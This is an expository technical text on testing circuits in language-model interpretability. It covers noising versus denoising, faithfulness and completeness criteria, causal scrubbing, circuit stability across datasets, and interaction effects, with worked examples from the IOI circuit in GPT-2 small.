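
| Prompt the model runs on | What the researcher patches in | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted values for everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Clean values for the circuit | The behaviour returns |
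| Clean | Corrupted values for the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Clean values for everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

The tests in the first two rows both check whether the circuit is enough by itself, but they can give different results because the model recomputes everything the researcher has not patched. Suppose a chain in which P copies the input, Q copies P, R copies Q, and the output equals R. Every value is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

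| Proposed circuit | Output after noising everything else | Output after denoising the circuit | Output with every node fixed at a saved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the proposed circuit is Q, noising everything else corrupts R, so the output is 0. Restoring Q in a corrupted run gives R a clean input, which R passes on even though it is not in the proposed circuit. Miller and colleagues warn that clean information can flow in this way through edges the circuit leaves out. If the proposed circuit is R, noising leaves R with corrupted input from Q, while denoising sets R to its saved clean value. Denoising needs only a cross-section of the chain, and Q and R are each one.

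The two tests become the same run if the researcher fixes every node, setting those inside the circuit to clean values and those outside to corrupted values, and handles the input in the same way. The starting prompt then makes no difference, because the model has nothing left to recompute. However, R alone still passes (last column), so this agreement does not make the test a good one.

The test works better on edges. The researcher holds every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value, feeds the clean input into the circuit's input edges, and lets the model recompute the rest. The run is the same whether it starts from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and a circuit that lacks any edge of the chain fails the test.

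Noising the nodes outside a circuit is not equivalent to denoising those inside it when a test patches only some of the model's nodes. Wang and colleagues patched attention heads but left the MLP layers and token embeddings alone. If the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit are noised, the model runs on the clean prompt and "Mary" is still available in the embeddings. Denoising the 26 heads inside the circuit instead runs the model on a prompt with three unrelated names, so "Mary" can come only from the restored heads.

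### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every node that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no node that is irrelevant to the task.

To score faithfulness, they divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, which gave 87% for the IOI circuit.

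Their completeness criterion compares the circuit with the model under further damage. The researcher removes the same set of nodes, $K$, from both, and the two outputs should match whichever nodes of the circuit $K$ contains. As Chen and colleagues write it, the distance

$$D(C \setminus K \,\|\, G \setminus K)$$

should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit $C$, where $G$ is the whole model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so researchers can only test a sample, which may miss the sets that matter. Chen and colleagues therefore use the simpler removal test from the previous section, which corrupts the circuit and checks that the behaviour disappears.

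The next table applies these tests to a gate with two input edges, A and B. Each number is the gate's output on the clean prompt after the researcher corrupts the specified edges.

| Gate | Edges in the circuit | Everything else corrupted | Circuit corrupted | Faithful? | Passes the removal test? | Complete by the 2022 criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A and B | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
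| AND | A | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| OR | A and B | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OR | A | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

A small circuit can pass the faithfulness test with one edge of the OR gate and the removal test with one edge of the AND gate. The two completeness tests disagree on the second row, a circuit with only one input of an AND gate. This circuit cannot produce the behaviour, but it passes the removal test because removing it from the model breaks the gate. The 2022 criterion rejects it because $K$ can be empty, which makes the comparison the same as the faithfulness test. A researcher who uses the removal test therefore also needs a separate faithfulness test.

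Redundancy also makes minimality harder to test. Each edge of the OR gate looks irrelevant if the researcher removes it alone. A fair test of A has to remove B first and then check whether removing A has an effect, as conditional co-ablation does for backup heads.

The 26-head IOI circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

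### Causal scrubbing

The tests above check which components a circuit contains, but not whether the researcher understands what they do. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, checks both. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher first states what each node in the circuit represents. The procedure then replaces each node's activation with one from another input that should be equivalent under that hypothesis. If a node supposedly detects whether a number is even, its activation on 4 can be replaced with its activation on 10, and the output should stay the same. The procedure also replaces activations outside the circuit with ones from other inputs.

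An ordinary faithfulness test leaves the node's activation on 4 in place, so it would miss a later layer that uses the exact number.

The IOI circuit is a partial example. If the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions should work equally well. Wang and colleagues' earlier result for renamed sentences shows that this replacement lowers the logit difference, so that description of the heads is incomplete. A faithfulness test that left these heads clean would not have shown this.

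Causal scrubbing gives each path through the network its own copy of the input, so the same node can receive different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through or around each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million, before counting separate heads or token positions. Miller and colleagues say the method is often intractable and leave it out of their experiments. Unlike causal scrubbing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version of path patching does not require an explanation of each node.

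Causal scrubbing is stricter about what a circuit's components do, but it does not detect when a hypothesis omits a redundant component. If a hypothesis includes only input A of an OR gate, scrubbing randomises input B and keeps A equivalent to its clean value. The gate stays on, so the hypothesis passes.

### How the method changes the score

Miller and colleagues retested published circuits while varying details of the method. In the IOI tests, they always started from a clean run and corrupted the components outside the circuit.

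| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Patch edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average activations over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

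The original score was 87%, but other combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Patching edges at the specified positions gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. A score over 100% means that, on balance, the parts outside the circuit were lowering the logit difference.

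The score also varied between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's own logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while giving a logit difference that is too large on some prompts and too small on others.

The replacement value had an even larger effect on a circuit for recalling athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8B. The model chooses between football, baseball and basketball, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. Replacing all the model's activations with averages gave roughly the same accuracy. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, and so did replacing only the activations outside the circuit this way. The corrupted activations push the model toward a wrong sport,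 and the circuit was too weak to overcome them. The circuit did far better when the activations outside it were replaced with averages. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate factual recall, not to describe the full circuit, so the 0% does not refute their conclusion.

In a compiled Tracr model, Miller and colleagues could check the effect of the replacement value against a known program. The model computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge from the input carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with zero removes the position information, so the edge has to be in the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out.

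This explains why ACDC did poorly on such models with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues compared the circuits with a reference that was correct only for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference that matched the corrupted activations, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

Some of this variation is reasonable, because the tests measure different things. Averaging activations over IOI-like sentences preserves the fact that the answer should be a name, while zero ablation does not, so a researcher can choose the method that fits the claim. A circuit defined by edges or token positions needs a test that distinguishes them. Variation caused by the number of prompts in the average is harder to defend, since that number has nothing to do with what the circuit is supposed to compute.

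### How much circuits vary between datasets

Repeating the same search on different prompts can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied EAP, EAP-IG and related gradient methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using IOI, subject-verb agreement and the "greater than" task. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

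| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Draw prompts from the same dataset again, allowing repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Use new datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the model. The last row is hard to compare with the others because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model had errors of about 0.75 on that task, so leaving that task out may account for much of the last row's lower average.

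Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. The average in their own experiments was well below 0.8.

They also kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one IOI circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.071 with the median circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges, so they must have shared just one. However, every IOI circuit in this comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can infer little from their lack of overlap about circuits that work.

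The "greater than" results are more informative. Six of the seven settings gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20, yet one of these circuits shared only three edges with the 28-edge median circuit. The smaller circuit had ten edges, so its index could have been at most 0.36, even if all ten had been in the median circuit.

#### Where the variation comes from

The variation comes partly from the model and partly from the estimates. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching effects for individual edges in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

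When many edges have average effects close to the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit, a small change in the data can move some of them into the circuit and others out. Variation in an edge's effect between prompts is a smaller problem and does not by itself make a circuit unstable. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves an uncertainty of only about 5% in the average effect.

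Redundancy can also make a search find different circuits on different runs. Suppose a circuit consists of 60 two-input OR gates, and a search keeps one input of each gate at random. Two runs will agree on about 30 gates and have a Jaccard index of about 30/90, or 0.33, even though both circuits are fully faithful. Méloux and colleagues found that the index for GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around several values, which could mean that several distinct circuits fit the data. They note that a few edges near the cutoff could also cause this clustering.

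Chen and colleagues attribute variation between runs mainly to OR gates. For ACDC on IOI, their combined search produced 3.4 fewer differing edges at a circuit size of 100 and 127 fewer at 5,000. They explain the larger improvement by saying that larger circuits contain more OR gates. As a share of the greatest possible difference, however, the improvement fell from 1.7% to 1.3%.

A researcher who finds two different circuits can test directly whether they are redundant. If each can replace the other, both should be faithful, and removing both should damage performance much more than removing either one alone.

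### Why single effects do not add up

Faithfulness and removal tests patch many components together, so they also include interactions between those components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* gives an exact formula for these interactions under noising. Let $Y(\emptyset)$ be the metric on an ordinary clean run and $Y(S)$ the metric after corrupting every component in a set $S$. For two components, the cross-interaction (xINT) is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting both separate effects:

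$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\})\big] - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

It also equals the change in A's noising effect when B is already corrupted. Single-component interaction (INT) compares a component with its entire bypass, whereas xINT can compare two individual components.

| Gate | Effect of A alone | Effect of B alone | Joint effect | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
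| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The signs for AND and OR are the reverse of those for INT. Corrupting A leaves nothing for B to affect in an AND gate, but makes B essential in an OR gate.

For larger sets, the joint effect includes a term for every pair, every group of three, and so on:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(S) = \sum_{M \in S} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

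Three components have four interaction terms, and 26 heads have about 67 million. Measuring the joint effect takes one patched run per prompt, but finding which interactions produced it can take a great many runs.

Cross-interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small. On the "greater than" task, corrupting the layer 1 MLP lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and corrupting the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. These add up to 0.891, but corrupting both lowers it by 1.107. The extra 0.216 suggests that the two layers partly do the same job. On IOI, corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and corrupting induction head 5.5 lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so corrupting both lowers it by about 1.79 instead of 2.30. This fits their roles, since the induction head supplies the signal that the S-inhibition head passes on.

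Two heads can have a positive xINT even when they perform different functions and so are not redundant. The S-inhibition heads, for example, also have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers. Corrupting head 10.7, a negative name mover, improves the logit difference by 1.25 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is intact, but by only 0.62 when head 8.6 is already corrupted. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference less without head 8.6.

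### Removing 144 heads does less damage than removing 26

The same preprint divides the attention heads into two sets, the 26 in the IOI circuit and the other 118. Across 1,000 prompt pairs, it replaces head outputs with those from sentences containing unrelated names. The last column uses an assumed clean logit difference of 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Circuit's 26 heads | Other 118 heads | Fall in logit difference | Approximate logit difference left |
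|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0 | 3.56 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 4.75 | −1.19 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 3.68 | −0.12 |

Corrupting every head therefore does less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few extreme prompts do not explain the difference.

With all 144 heads corrupted, no head carries information about Mary or John, and the model gives the two names almost equal logits. With only the circuit corrupted, the other 118 heads still read the clean prompt, and together they push the model towards "John". Corrupting them as well removes this push and raises the logit difference by 1.08. When the circuit is intact, corrupting the same 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Corrupting the circuit therefore changes the contribution of the clean 118 heads from +1.44 to −1.08, and this change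 of −2.52 is the cross-interaction between the two sets.

The preprint does not identify which of the 118 heads cause the harm. Heads that promote names from the text might favour "John" because it occurs twice in the clean sentence, unless the circuit signals which name to ignore, but the experiment does not test this.

The second row of the table is a faithfulness test. The circuit keeps about 60% of the logit difference, well below the original 87%. The two tests used different replacement values and token positions, and Miller and colleagues found that both differences lower the score.

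The result also shows that a larger fall in logit difference in the removal test doesn't mean a circuit is more complete. Removing all the model's heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while removing the 26-head circuit lowers it by 4.75. By that measure, the 26 heads would appear more complete than the whole model, which is a complete circuit by definition. It is better to compare the result of a removal with the fully corrupted model. Removing a complete circuit should leave the model with no preference between the names, so a preference for "John" shows that heads outside the circuit still respond to the clean prompt.
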